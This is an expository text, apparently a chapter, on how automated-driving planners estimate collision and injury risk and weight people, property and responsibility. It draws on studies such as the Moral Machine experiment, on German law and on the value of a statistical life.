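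The estimate is still likely to be too low, because the probability of a collision at some point in the two seconds cannot be less than the probability at the worst moment, and is usually more. An exact figure would require knowing how the prediction errors at successive moments are related. Geisslinger accepts that the approximation is necessary, because the probabilities come from a neural network that produces a separate bell curve for each moment.

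The maximum also doesn't reflect how long the danger lasts. Suppose one trajectory has a risk of 0.003 for a tenth of a second and almost none afterwards, while another has a risk of 0.0024 for the full two seconds. A planner that uses the maximum chooses the second. The planner in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* adds up the risks over time, with a discount that the designer can set, and would choose the first unless the discount was very steep. But an undiscounted sum roughly doubles if the planner checks twice as many moments, even though the danger is the same.

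One person may also face several possible collisions. Geisslinger and colleagues treat collisions with different road users as independent and combine the risks R₁, R₂ and so on as

R = 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂)…(1 − Rₙ).

This formula makes sense because each R is a probability of serious injury. Multiplying the chances of escaping each collision without serious injury gives the chance of escaping all of them that way, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of at least one serious injury. Risks of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003 combine to 0.00599, almost the same as their sum, and the difference matters only when the risks are large. The planner uses this formula only for the ego vehicle, when it checks a trajectory against the risk ceiling, because it cannot detect all the dangers that other people face.

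When the probabilities belong to different people, the same formula instead gives the probability that at least one of them is injured. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses it this way for the two parties to a crash, because its safety criterion counts crashes with at least one injury. If both parties are certain to be injured, the result is 1, the same as if only one were. A utilitarian rule has to count two injuries as worse than one, so it must add risks across people.

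### Moral choices inside the estimate

Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately avoid ranking death against an injury that limits someone for life. But MAIS3+ still sets their relative weight, because every injury of grade 3 or above counts the same, including a fatal one, and anything below grade 3 counts as nothing.

This can change the car's choice. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* reproduces a model by Joksch, in which the probability of a death in a two-vehicle collision is approximately (Δv / 31.74)⁴, with Δv in metres per second. Suppose that a crash is unavoidable, and the planner can cause a change of speed of 25 m/s to one car occupant or 15 m/s to each of five. Applying Joksch's formula to each person, and the invented curve for protected road users to serious injuries, gives these expected numbers:

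| | Serious injuries or worse | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| One person at 25 m/s | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Five people at 15 m/s | 0.74 | 0.25 |

A planner endangers the one person if it minimises serious injuries and the five if it minimises deaths. The engineer can't avoid choosing between these goals by leaving deaths out of the model.

*EPSM* (2025), a metric for judging how safe a self-driving car's perception is, ranks death above other injuries. If the probability of death is at least 50%, the severity score is between 0.8 and 1. Otherwise, if the probability of a MAIS3+ injury is at least 50%, the score is from 0.2 to just under 0.8. If only the probability of a MAIS2+ injury reaches 50%, the score is at most 0.2. The score can jump sharply at these boundaries. With a 60% chance of a MAIS3+ injury, raising the chance of death from 49% to 50% raises the score from 0.32 to 0.8.

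When such scores are added up, the choice of scale also determines whether many slight injuries can equal one grave one. On the EPSM scale, five certain MAIS2+ injuries at 0.2 each would equal one certain death. On Geisslinger and colleagues' measure, no number of grade 2 injuries would equal a death, because each counts as zero. Small probabilities of serious injury still add up on that measure. In the trolley example, five injuries of 0.2 total 1, which seemed to equate five moderate injuries with a death. If 0.2 is instead each person's probability of a MAIS3+ injury, the total is one expected serious injury. It is easier to defend treating that as equal to another serious injury, though not necessarily to a death.

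Fitting a model to crash records also involves choices. When the Munich researchers fitted their curve, a crash on the driver's side came out worse than the same crash on the passenger side, because the driver's seat is always or nearly always occupied. They removed the difference by making the impact areas symmetrical, so that the model would not be biased against front-seat passengers. That is right if H describes the danger to a person who is in the seat. But the ego vehicle usually can't tell who is in another car. A utilitarian who wanted the fewest expected injuries would therefore have a reason to keep the difference, since the passenger seat may be empty.

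American police reports also reflect American vehicles and roads, and they leave out crashes that nobody reported. Those crashes are mostly mild, so the curve is probably too high at low speeds. The researchers deliberately exclude age and sex, but older people suffer serious injuries at lower speeds than younger adults, so a curve without age understates the danger to them. Using age to predict injury is different from valuing people differently by age, but a car that used age in its predictions would still tend to steer away from older people and closer to younger ones.

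### Errors that reverse a choice

If every harm value is too high by the same proportion, a planner that compares trajectories by risk alone still makes the same choice. If it also applies a risk ceiling or weighs risk against delay, it may reject a trajectory it should have allowed or accept too long a delay, but it still ranks the risks correctly. Errors that affect one group more than another are more dangerous, and recent injury research suggests several ways they could arise.

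Geisslinger and colleagues' formula has no term for the height of the vehicle's front end, which Monfort and Mueller (2024) consider together with impact speed in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*. Mass is a poor substitute for height. If the car in the pedestrian example weighed 3,000 kg instead of 1,500 kg, the pedestrian's change of speed would rise only from 9.5 to 9.8 m/s. The model could therefore underestimate the harm a car with a high front does to pedestrians without similarly underestimating the harm to its passengers.

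*Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022) instead estimates the risk to people in cars from how far the front of the vehicle would crumple. For the 2010 Toyota Yaris it models, crumpling of up to 0.59 m counts as low risk. This method accounts for the car's deformation, which Δv leaves out, but a planner would need a similar model for every kind of car it might hit.

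Some of the curves also rest on few crashes. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) fits curves for severe and fatal injuries to crashes in GIDAS, a German accident database. The curve for cyclists is higher and steeper than the one for car occupants. For collisions between cars, the researchers wanted separate curves for three impact zones, but one zone had too few crashes, so they merged it with another.

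Fitting a separate curve for each grade of injury can give MAIS1+ a lower probability than MAIS3+. This is impossible, because anyone with an injury of at least grade 3 also has one of at least grade 1. *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2025) reports that a published US curve for MAIS1+ agrees poorly with the curves for worse injuries when Δv exceeds 85 km/h, and uses it only below that value.

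Another error comes from using a single predicted speed. Because the harm curve bends, harm at the average speed is not the same as average harm. With the invented coefficients, a pedestrian hit at 10 m/s has a harm of 0.24. If the speed is equally likely to be 5 or 15 m/s, the average harm is 0.32, a third higher. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, avoid this by defining risk as expected severity:

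R = ∫ s(z) p(z) dz,

where z stands for the other road user's position, heading and speed, s is the severity of the collision that would result, p is the probability density, and the integral covers every combination that leads to a collision. They cover each vehicle with overlapping circles and can give each pair of circles its own severity function, so that a front-to-side crash can count as worse than a front-to-rear one. The circles cover slightly more than the vehicle, and the method therefore tends to overestimate the collision probability rather than underestimate it. It runs fast enough for planning in real time. Its example severity function uses kinetic energy, though, and someone would still have to relate that to injuries.

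In the first example, a small error in estimating the harm to the cyclist can change which gap the car chooses. If h is that harm, the total risk in millionths is 1,000h + 10 for the narrow gap and 100h + 401 for the wide one. At the example's value of h = 0.6, a utilitarian rule selects the wide gap. The totals are equal at h = 0.43, and below that the rule selects the narrow gap. On the invented curve for unprotected road users, harms of 0.6 and 0.43 correspond to impact speeds of 14.7 m/s and 12.5 m/s, so underestimating the speed by about 8 km/h would be enough to send the car through the wrong gap.

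## Putting a value on people

Once a planner has a probability and a harm for each person, it can calculate everybody's risk. To compare trajectories it must then add those risks up, and the total depends on how much each person counts:

V(u) = a₁R₁(u) + a₂R₂(u) + … + aₙRₙ(u),

where u is a trajectory, Rᵢ is the risk to person i and aᵢ is that person's weight. When risks to people are all that is at stake, only the ratios between the weights matter, because doubling every weight leaves the ranking as it was. So nobody has to decide what a life is worth in money to choose between two people. (Governments do use such a sum, the value of a statistical life, when they compare safety with money.)

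The choice of weights can reverse a decision even when every estimate stays the same. Suppose a ten-year-old has run into the road against a red signal. If the car brakes in its lane, the child's risk is 3 in 1,000. If it swerves, the child is safe, but the 70-year-old driver of an oncoming car faces a risk of 4 in 1,000. Nobody else is in danger. These numbers, like the weights in the table, are invented.

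| Weighting | Child | Driver | The car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone counts as one | 3 | 4 | brakes in its lane |
| Remaining years of life (70 and 15) | 210 | 60 | swerves |
| Double weight for people on foot | 6 | 4 | swerves |
| Half weight for whoever caused the danger | 1.5 | 4 | brakes in its lane |

### Everyone counts as one

Setting every person's weight to 1 is the most direct way to apply the utilitarian claim that a given amount of well-being counts the same whoever enjoys it. It requires no personal information about anyone. It favors groups over people who are alone, since five people on one path outweigh one person on the other. Critics object that a child has more to lose than a pensioner, that a car should give extra protection to its own passengers, or that someone who causes a danger should bear more of it.

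This weighting requires a headcount. A car can usually count pedestrians and cyclists, unless they block each other from view, but people inside vehicles are harder to count. Windows reflect the sky or have a dark tint, seats and headrests hide people in the back, and a small child may sit below the window line. At night, little of an oncoming car is visible except its headlights. Radar and laser scanners mainly measure the outside of a vehicle. The car also has to decide within a second or two.

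Geisslinger and colleagues count each vehicle, including the ego vehicle, as one road user, regardless of how many people are in it. A car with four people in it then has the same weight as one pedestrian. The alternative is to multiply the risk by the average number of people in a vehicle of that type. If 60% of vans carry one person, 30% carry two and 10% carry five, the average is 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.7, so a van's risk is multiplied by 1.7. This average will be wrong for almost every van, but it gives the correct expected harm as long as everyone on board would suffer about equally and fuller vans are no more likely to crash. The average should be calculated separately for each type of vehicle, because a driverless delivery van, for example, may carry nobody.

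Mixing the two methods produces a bias. The ego vehicle can count its own passengers with seat and seat-belt sensors. If it counts four passengers as four and every other vehicle as one, it gives them four times the weight of four people in an identical oncoming car. The rule would give extra weight to the car's own passengers, which belongs in an egoist rule, even though nobody chose to add it. Cars could broadcast how many people they carry, but owners would have a reason to exaggerate, since other cars would take more care to avoid cars that reported more people.

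### Age and remaining years of life

Instead of counting everyone as one, a utilitarian could argue that the harm of a death depends on the years it takes away. Utilitarians add up well-being, and a death at ten destroys more future well-being than a death at 70. Health researchers use a related measure, the disability-adjusted life year, which roughly counts years of healthy life lost.

A car that weighted people by their remaining years of life would need to know their ages, and preferably their health. A camera may be able to tell a child from an adult, but it can't reliably tell a 45-year-old from a 60-year-old, even though the younger person could have 15 more years to live. Children would benefit most from this weighting, while older people would be at a disadvantage, as would people with a short life expectancy if the car took health into account. Many of those at a disadvantage would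 object that their lives are not worth less.

*Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) points out that age can enter the calculation twice, through an older person's frailty and through the social importance people attach to the old. An engineer who merges both into a single "age factor" cannot tell which of them determined a particular manoeuvre.

### What people choose in surveys and simulators

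The largest collection of public opinion on such weights comes from an online game. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues report 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each scene showed a self-driving car in an unavoidable accident. One group of one to five characters would die if the car stayed on course, and another would die if it swerved. Players clicked on the outcome they preferred.

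A session had 13 scenes. One was entirely random, and the other 12 tested six factors twice each: species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The game also randomly varied which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one of the groups was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This let the researchers estimate the effect of each factor by averaging over the others.

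Players most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing old ones, so players spared the young roughly three times out of four. They had a moderate preference for sparing people crossing legally and a weak one for sparing pedestrians over passengers. They also tended to favour women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people.

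These preferences differ between countries. The researchers compared 130 countries with at least 100 respondents each and found three clusters. The preference for the young was much weaker in the cluster that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and much stronger in the one made up largely of Latin American countries and places with French influence. Respondents from countries with more economic inequality also treated characters of high and low status more unequally. Weights based on local opinion would therefore vary by country, and in unequal countries they would tend to put the poor in more danger.

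The survey also does not supply weights that a planner could use. Players spared the young three times out of four, which shows how common the preference is but not how strong. Two populations could produce that same result even if one valued a child slightly more than an adult and the other valued a child as much as ten adults. Players also knew exactly who was in each group and who would die. A real car might detect an object that is 80% likely to be a child and have a 1% chance of hitting it. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that these certainties are unrealistic, and that their players chose to take part and may not represent their countries.

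A second kind of evidence comes from simulated driving. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) analysed the choices of 189 people wearing virtual-reality headsets. Each participant drove through fog at a fixed 36 km/h and had four seconds to choose between two lanes, with computer-generated figures standing in the way.

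When one lane held one adult and the other held two, four or six, at most 12 of the 189 participants hit the larger group. Most also spared children over adults, and adults over old men. To check that participants were not just sparing the smaller figure, the researchers included a kneeling adult as tall as the child, and participants still spared the child more often. Most were willing to drive onto a sidewalk and hit one person there to avoid several in the road. In another part of the experiment, participants could avoid hitting a group only by driving off a cliff. In the model that best fitted these choices, participants consistently sacrificed themselves once the group reached five.

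The researchers call this behaviour utilitarian, but they observed only that people hit fewer avatars. All the adults were alike and a collision was certain, so the results cannot show whether participants were minimising the number of people hit or the total harm. Some participants said afterwards that the car was too slow to kill anyone, and at least one drove into the group for that reason instead of going over the cliff. Sacrificing oneself is also much easier in virtual reality. The participants' average age was 24, and two-thirds of them were men. Geisslinger and colleagues cite the study as evidence that most road users prefer the lowest total risk, but participants never chose between risks.

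### From preferences to rules

Some of the unequal treatment in the Moral Machine results may come from the game's format, which made players choose one group or the other. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, ran several studies with a revised design in which participants could ask for equal treatment. They conclude that the trolley-style format produced the apparent preference for inequality. But their results also depend on the format. In a second study with less favourable wording, the share of participants choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. People may not have a fixed view on whether to treat everyone equally.

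Even a perfect survey would leave a gap between what people prefer and what a car should do. Harris (2019), in *The Immoral Machine*, sets out the reasoning he thinks lies behind the survey in four steps:

1. Find out what the public would prefer to happen.
2. Use this to claim popular acceptance, and to persuade buyers and manufacturers that the cars have the best solutions.
3. Presume that the public's agreement gives moral licence for those preferences.
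4. Treat the licence as permission to program cars to spare or condemn people outside them when those people's deaths will save the car and its occupants.

Harris argues that the survey fails on all four counts. The third step looks weakest, because a majority can agree on an arrangement that is unjust to the minority it harms. If players in unequal countries prefer to save executives, their agreement does not justify that preference to homeless people. Kim and colleagues similarly argue that observing what people believe cannot establish what is right.

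But Awad and colleagues claim only part of this. They write that public preferences should not necessarily be the primary arbiter of policy. They want policymakers to know those preferences because they predict that people may otherwise refuse to buy self-driving cars or tolerate them on the road. Harris's criticism therefore applies fully to an engineer who copies the survey results into a cost function, but less to a government that uses them to anticipate a public outcry.

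In a comment on the survey, Nagler and Helbing argue that any departure from impartiality gives a select group an advantage and so weakens the incentive to reduce risk for everyone. They do not explain how, but here is one possibility. If cars already steered away from executives, executives would have less reason to support lower speed limits or pay for better brakes, and they are among the people with the most influence over such things. The size of this effect is unknown. A utilitarian can accept this argument because it concerns consequences, and it would count against unequal weights even if they seemed to reduce harm in each manoeuvre.

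Their alternative is to give everyone the same weight and randomise decisions, which differs from using a utilitarian sum with equal weights. If one path kills five people and the other kills one, a car using the sum counts each death equally and always takes the path that kills one. Tossing a coin gives each person an equal chance of survival, but leads to three deaths on average. Anyone who specifies that a car must "treat people equally" has to say which of these they mean.

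### Vulnerability

A car can recognise a pedestrian or cyclist much more easily than it can estimate a person's age, so weighting by type of road user is technically simple. Justifying the extra weight is harder. The harm estimate already allows for a collision hurting a pedestrian more than a person in a car, so giving pedestrians extra weight because they are more fragile would count their fragility twice.

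There are better reasons for a higher weight. Pedestrians and cyclists bring much less danger into traffic because they are light and slow, and Geisslinger and colleagues remark that there would be hardly any traffic deaths without motor vehicles. They also note that an expert group advising the European Commission wants vulnerable road users to have a level of protection similar to everyone else's. Counting everyone equally does not achieve this. In their simulations, pedestrians and cyclists still had higher risks than other groups under the planner meant to be fair, because they suffer more harm in a collision.

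Giving extra weight to pedestrians' injuries shifts risk onto car occupants. If those injuries count double, a planner will accept almost two expected serious injuries to people in vehicles to prevent one to a pedestrian. A utilitarian would need evidence of some further benefit, such as more people choosing to walk, to agree to that.

Taking vulnerability into account creates a problem even for a planner that gives everyone equal weight. Evans and colleagues describe Goodall's example of a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. Minimising harm means hitting the rider with the helmet, who is more likely to survive. If riders knew this, they would have less reason to wear helmets, and injuries overall could rise. If the car instead hits the rider without a helmet, it appears to punish him for breaking the law. Evans and colleagues suggest that it may be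 wise to leave helmets out of the decision, although they clearly affect the harm. A utilitarian could agree if they judged the policy as a whole rather than each crash.

### Ethical Valence Theory

Evans and colleagues' Ethical Valence Theory combines age, vulnerability and a limited preference for passengers. Every road user has a claim on the car not to be harmed. Each person's "valence" expresses how acceptable the public finds it for the car to satisfy their claim, and a "moral profile" settles conflicts between the people in the car and everyone else.

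1. The software checks whether it faces a dilemma. The car has three duties: not to endanger its passengers, not to endanger other road users and to obey traffic law. If no available action respects these duties, the ethical part of the software takes over from the normal planner.
2. It measures the strength of each person's claim by the harm that the person would suffer. This is the change of speed multiplied by 1/(1 − P), where P is the probability of a serious injury at that change of speed. The multiplier is 2 when P is 50% and 10 when P is 90%.
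3. It ranks road users by valence. The example ranking, from the top, is young pedestrians, old pedestrians, young people in vehicles, old people in vehicles, other adult pedestrians and other adults in vehicles. "Young" means up to 18 and "old" means 65 or over.
4. It applies the moral profile. Under "risk-averse altruism", the car protects the road user with the highest valence unless the risk to its own passengers is severe. Under "threshold egoism", it protects its passengers unless the risk to someone with a higher valence is severe. A risk counts as severe above a set change of speed, for example 7.78 m/s in a frontal collision between vehicles.

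The worked example has a car carrying a child and two adults. It must hit an oncoming car with a young person and an old person inside, a child on foot, or a wall. The decision depends on the profile and on how fast the car is going:

| Profile | At 15 m/s | At 7.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse altruism | hits the child on foot | hits the wall |
| Threshold egoism | hits the wall | hits the child on foot |

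At the higher speed, hitting the wall would severely injure the passengers, so the altruist profile protects them. The danger to the child on foot is also severe, so the egoist profile drives into the wall. A buyer who chose a profile by its name would get the opposite of what they expected in the more dangerous of the two cases. This happens because each profile switches completely from protecting one side to protecting the other at a threshold. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that many compromises between the two are possible.

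The ranking also differs from any utilitarian sum because the theory deliberately avoids adding up different people's claims, so one child on foot ranks above a bus full of adults. The number of people matters only in comparing groups, where a vehicle with more high-ranking people in it takes precedence. To rank the oncoming car in the example, the software needs the ages of the two people inside, information that a real car lacks. Evans and colleagues describe the work as a "what if" study to help legislators and regulators, and do not present the two profiles as the only possible solutions.

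### A discount for causing the danger

Geisslinger and colleagues' planner reduces the weight of people who are responsible for a dangerous situation. It calculates

J_R(u) = Σ rᵢ(u) Rᵢ(u), with 0 ≤ rᵢ < 1,

where rᵢ is road user i's degree of responsibility, and subtracts the result from the total risk. Since both terms have the same weight in the cost function, what remains of each person's risk is (1 − rᵢ)Rᵢ. In the opening example, an r of 0.5 reduced the child's 3 thousandths to 1.5.

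The two terms must also be on the same scale. The planner divides total risk by the number of road users, so it must divide the discount by that number too. Otherwise, with four road users, a person with an r of 0.5 would count for ¼ − ½ = −¼, and the planner would prefer trajectories that put that person in more danger, which the researchers specifically want to rule out.

The researchers never let r reach 1, because the planner would then give no weight to the responsible person's risk. Any small gain for somebody else, or a slightly smoother ride, could be enough reason to drive at a jaywalker. But a limit just below 1 gives little protection. At 0.99, the car would impose almost 100 units of risk on the responsible person to spare someone else one unit. The researchers leave the size of the discount for each kind of violation to future research, so a builder would have to choose and justify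 a much lower ceiling.

Responsibility can arise on three grounds:

- **Breaking traffic rules.** The software works out the area that each road user could physically and legally reach by a given moment. If a possible collision lies inside that area, the road user is not responsible for it under the traffic rules. If it lies outside and is physically possible, he must have broken a rule to get there.
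- **Driving a heavy vehicle.** Motorised road users get a small amount of responsibility however well they behave, depending on their mass and the risk it brings.
- **Having had other options.** In a rear-end collision, for example, the driver behind is usually responsible.

The car therefore needs information on the traffic rules, the state of the signals and what each person could have done, but it has none on why they did what they did. Geisslinger and colleagues concede that a pedestrian who steps out carelessly differs from one who is running for his life, and that software cannot be expected to tell them apart. They do not discuss how their formula affects passengers. It counts a vehicle as one road user, so the discount for a speeding driver also applies to children in the back seat.

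The discount benefits people who follow the rules, and the researchers give two arguments for it. The first is that it is fair for those who create a risk to bear more of it. The second is deterrence, since pedestrians might otherwise learn to step in front of self-driving cars, knowing the cars will stop. Only deterrence matters to a utilitarian, because a broken leg hurts just as much when it is the pedestrian's own fault. Deterrence works only on people who know about the discount and think before they act, so it would not deter a ten-year-old chasing a ball.

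There is no evidence yet that it works. Geisslinger and colleagues left responsibility out of their simulations because the simulated road users did not react to the car. To test deterrence, they would need road users who change their behaviour as they learn what the cars do. The Moral Machine results do show some public support. Respondents in all three clusters of countries moderately preferred to spare people who were crossing legally, and this preference was stronger in richer countries and in those with a stronger rule of law. Awad and colleagues suggest that people elsewhere tolerate jaywalking more because they are used to seeing rule-breakers go unpunished.

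### What German law allows

A designer working in Germany cannot choose freely among these weights. In 2017 a government-appointed ethics commission published 20 rules for automated driving, which Awad and colleagues describe as the first official guidelines on such choices. Three points in the rules concern people.

Rule 9 forbids any distinction by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. This excludes life-year weights and conflicts with the preference for sparing the young, one of the strongest in the Moral Machine survey. Awad and colleagues warn of a severe backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child, and say that a government which gives children no special status must be ready to explain why. Evans and colleagues think that sorting people by type of road user, such as cyclist or pedestrian, may still be acceptable. Using a person's frailty to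 estimate harm is more doubtful, because frailty is part of physical constitution.

The position on weighing numbers of lives is less clear. Faulhaber and colleagues write that German law forbids a utilitarian approach to fatal crashes because it would involve valuing one life against another. Awad and colleagues read rule 9 as leaving open whether cars may sacrifice the few to save the many. The commission's distinction between known and unknown victims explains part of the disagreement. A planner that calculates risks falls somewhere between these two cases, because the cyclist in front of the car is a particular person but will only possibly become a victim.

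Rule 9 also prohibits the parties who create traffic risks from sacrificing people who are not involved, such as a pedestrian on the sidewalk. Most drivers in the simulator study in Osnabrück, Germany, drove onto the sidewalk to save a larger group, which the rule forbids.

Germany made part of this binding in its 2021 Act on Autonomous Driving, which amended the Road Traffic Act. A vehicle with an autonomous driving function must have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must consider the importance of what is at stake and give human life the highest priority. If every option endangers human lives, the system may not weight those lives further by personal characteristics. That last provision seems to rule out age weights. It does not mention numbers or responsibility, so it seems compatible with a planner that counts each person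 as one, and with a discount based on conduct. Geisslinger and colleagues cite compliance with such requirements as a reason for leaving age and gender out of their model.

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the United States, the European Union, China, Japan and the United Kingdom, reports that there are still no unified international norms for self-driving cars. A manufacturer that wants to sell the same software everywhere has a practical reason to follow the strictest rule, and so to leave age out of the weights even in countries where most people would include it.

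## Putting a value on property and animals

A planner that can compare risks to people also needs a rule for property and animals, such as parked cars, street lamps and dogs. Objects have no well-being, so a utilitarian counts damage to them only for its effect on somebody, such as a baker who loses her van and a week's income. Such a loss usually matters much less than an injury. An engineer can leave property out of the calculation, rank it strictly below people, or convert injury and damage into one unit.

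### Three ways to treat damage

Leaving property out is the simplest option, because the planner never has to estimate what anything costs. Geisslinger and colleagues exclude property damage from their harm score, arguing that personal injury must clearly take priority. Their planner still avoids objects, since it prefers trajectories without a collision. But when every trajectory ends in a collision, only risk to people counts. If hitting a hedge and hitting a shop window are equally safe for everyone, nothing in the harm score favors hitting the hedge.

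If people's safety has strict priority over property, an estimate of damage is needed only to choose between trajectories that are equally safe for people. Germany's Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving adopted this ranking in 2017 for harm that a car cannot avoid. Gerdes and Thornton's three rules follow the same strict order, with objects last. Two trajectories rarely carry exactly the same risk to people, so property will hardly ever affect the choice unless the engineer groups the risks into bands and treats those within a band as equal.

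Using one unit for all harm requires a damage estimate for every object and an exchange rate between damage and injury. The planner in *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction and Application in Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2024) adds up separately weighted costs for risk from other traffic, hitting the edge of the road, missing the planned speed and straying from the route. The researchers base the cost of hitting the road edge on the harm it could do, and they set all the weights by hand. The ratio between the weights for traffic risk and the road edge therefore implicitly sets an exchange rate between endangering a cyclist and hitting a barrier.

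*Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* derives its common unit more explicitly. It rates 0.59 m of crumpling, beyond which the passenger compartment starts to give way, the same as hitting a pedestrian at 15.68 m/s (about 56 km/h). The penalty then rises steeply, so that the planner gives the most weight to avoiding severe crashes. But the unit covers only injuries. Crumpling counts only as a sign of danger to the passengers, so a wrecked empty car would count for nothing.

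Money is the obvious unit for counting property damage alongside harm to people, because repair bills are already in money. The engineer then needs to put a monetary value on preventing a death.

### The value of a statistical life

Governments already have such a sum, the value of a statistical life. It comes from what people pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying:

value of a statistical life = amount paid ÷ reduction in the probability of death.

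The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) values a woman at $10 million if she would pay $1,000 to lower her annual risk of death by 1 in 10,000. *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions* applies the same reasoning to a group. If 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, one of them can be expected to die. If each would pay $900 to remove the risk, together they would pay $9 million to prevent that one death.

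Small reductions in risk, such as 1 in 10,000, aren't sold directly, so economists have to infer their price. Some study purchases, such as cars with better safety equipment, and others ask people about hypothetical choices. The US Department of Transportation relies on wage studies, which estimate how much more employers must pay for dangerous work after allowing for other differences between jobs. For its 2013 guidance, it identified 15 such studies and averaged nine of them to get $9.1 million in 2012 dollars. One of the studies it rejected gave about $36 million. The method also assumes workers know how dangerous their jobs are, which may not be true.

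The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. This value took effect on 20 March 2026. The department adjusts it for changes in prices and real incomes.

According to the US Department of Transportation's *Economic Values Used in Analyses*, every proposed and final rule needs an economic analysis, and some of these analyses use the value of a statistical life. Suppose a rule on truck brakes would cost $100 million and prevent ten deaths a year. Preventing those deaths is valued at $142 million, so the rule is worth its cost. The department uses the same value for everyone, regardless of age or income, which fits a planner that counts each person equally.

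The 2016 guidance stresses that the $9 million figure values reductions in risk, not life as such. In the group of 10,000, nobody knows who would die, and each member pays $900 to remove a very small chance that it will be her. If they learned that it would be Maria, she might pay everything she owned to survive, and probably no sum would persuade her to die. The $9 million measures neither amount. The guidance also assumes that payments rise in proportion to risk, but warns that this fails once the payment is a substantial part of a person's yearly income.

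The value of a statistical life applies to deaths, but Geisslinger and colleagues' H is the probability of a serious injury or worse. Multiplying the two would value a broken thigh bone as highly as a death. The planner needs either a separate estimate of the probability of death or a lower value for each grade of injury. The 2016 guidance sets policies for assigning values to injuries.

### Saving $50,000 of property

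Suppose that the ego vehicle cannot stop before it reaches an empty food truck that has stalled across its lane. Hitting the truck would certainly cause $50,000 of damage but hurt nobody. Steering onto the shoulder would avoid the damage, with some risk of killing a road worker. At an illustrative $13 million per statistical life, the two options break even when

p × $13,000,000 = $50,000,

which gives p ≈ 0.0038, or about 1 in 260.

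| Risk of death on the shoulder | Cost of that risk | Money rule | Strict priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $130,000 | hits the truck | hits the truck |
| 1 in 300 | $43,333 | takes the shoulder | hits the truck |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,300 | takes the shoulder | hits the truck |
| 1 in a million | $13 | takes the shoulder | hits the truck |

With the official $14.2 million, the break-even risk is 1 in 284, so updating the figure makes little difference.

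The money rule looks worst just below the break-even point. It would accept a 1 in 300 chance of killing a road worker to save a food truck, and the evidence behind the dollar value of a life does not support this. The department gives 1 in 10,000 a year as an example of the risks it has in mind, and this risk is 33 times as high. People in the wage studies also accept danger in return for something, whereas the road worker has not agreed to the risk and gets nothing for it, while the truck's owner avoids a $50,000 loss.

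A money rule also gives the most protection to the most expensive property. It would let a self-driving car impose a risk of death of up to 1 in 43 on a worker to save a $300,000 sports car, but only up to 1 in 4,333 to save a $3,000 hatchback. Using one average value for all cars would remove this difference, and the software would not need to recognise expensive models.

The estimate of risk may be wrong too. In the earlier example of the car drawing level with a cyclist, a modest change in the spread of the prediction made the collision probability about 17 times as high. If the planner could underestimate a risk by that factor, its estimate would have to be below about 1 in 4,400 for us to be confident that the true risk was below 1 in 260.

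Strict priority looks worst when the risk is tiny. If the risk of death is 1 in a million, a car following strict priority gives up $50,000 of property to avoid a risk valued at $13 under the money rule. If cars made this choice a million times, they would destroy $50 billion of property to prevent one expected death. If that money were spent on safety instead, it could prevent about 3,800 deaths at $13 million each.

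Giving people strict priority over property would, if applied consistently, stop the car from driving at all. A delivery van puts pedestrians at some risk for the sake of its parcels. If no amount of property could justify any risk to a person, the van would have to stay in the depot. Saving a passenger time is hardly a stronger reason than protecting property, so most other cars would have to stay parked too. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that authorities already accept some risk in exchange for mobility whenever they set a speed limit. The German commission avoids this result by giving life unconditional priority only when harm is unavoidable.

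A risk ceiling can combine the two rules. If the ceiling is a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, the planner compares smaller risks with property damage in money, valuing each accepted risk at no more than $130, and ignores property when the risk is larger. The car then takes the shoulder when the risk is 1 in a million and hits the truck when it is 1 in 300, which seems right in both cases. However, the ceiling creates the same kind of jump as the edge of a band. It also limits the risk of each manoeuvre but not the fleet's total risk, which the designer should track too.

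### Property whose loss endangers people

Some property damage injures people. The Ethics Commission gives the examples of an oil spill from a road tanker and the collapse of a city's power grid. It acknowledges that a car cannot systematically minimise injuries without considering the injuries that damaged property would cause. It still keeps the simple ranking of people above property, because it prefers a rule that engineers can implement now and that prevents the most accidents in most cases to one that they cannot yet build.

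An approximate calculation seems feasible for a fuel tanker. Suppose the ego vehicle must either scrape a parked tanker or swerve towards a motorcyclist. Scraping the tanker hurts nobody directly, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a fire that would seriously injure five people. Swerving has a 1 in 500 chance of seriously injuring the motorcyclist. These numbers are invented.

| | Direct injuries expected | All injuries expected |
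|---|---|---|
| Scrape the tanker | 0 | 0.005 |
| Swerve | 0.002 | 0.002 |

A planner that counts only direct injuries scrapes the tanker, while one that also counts injuries from the fire swerves. The second planner can still rank people strictly above property, because it is comparing injuries with injuries. To make the comparison, it has to recognise a tanker and estimate how many people are nearby, and it needs the rate at which tankers catch fire in such collisions. It could recognise the tanker by its shape and warning plates, and take the fire rate from crash records.

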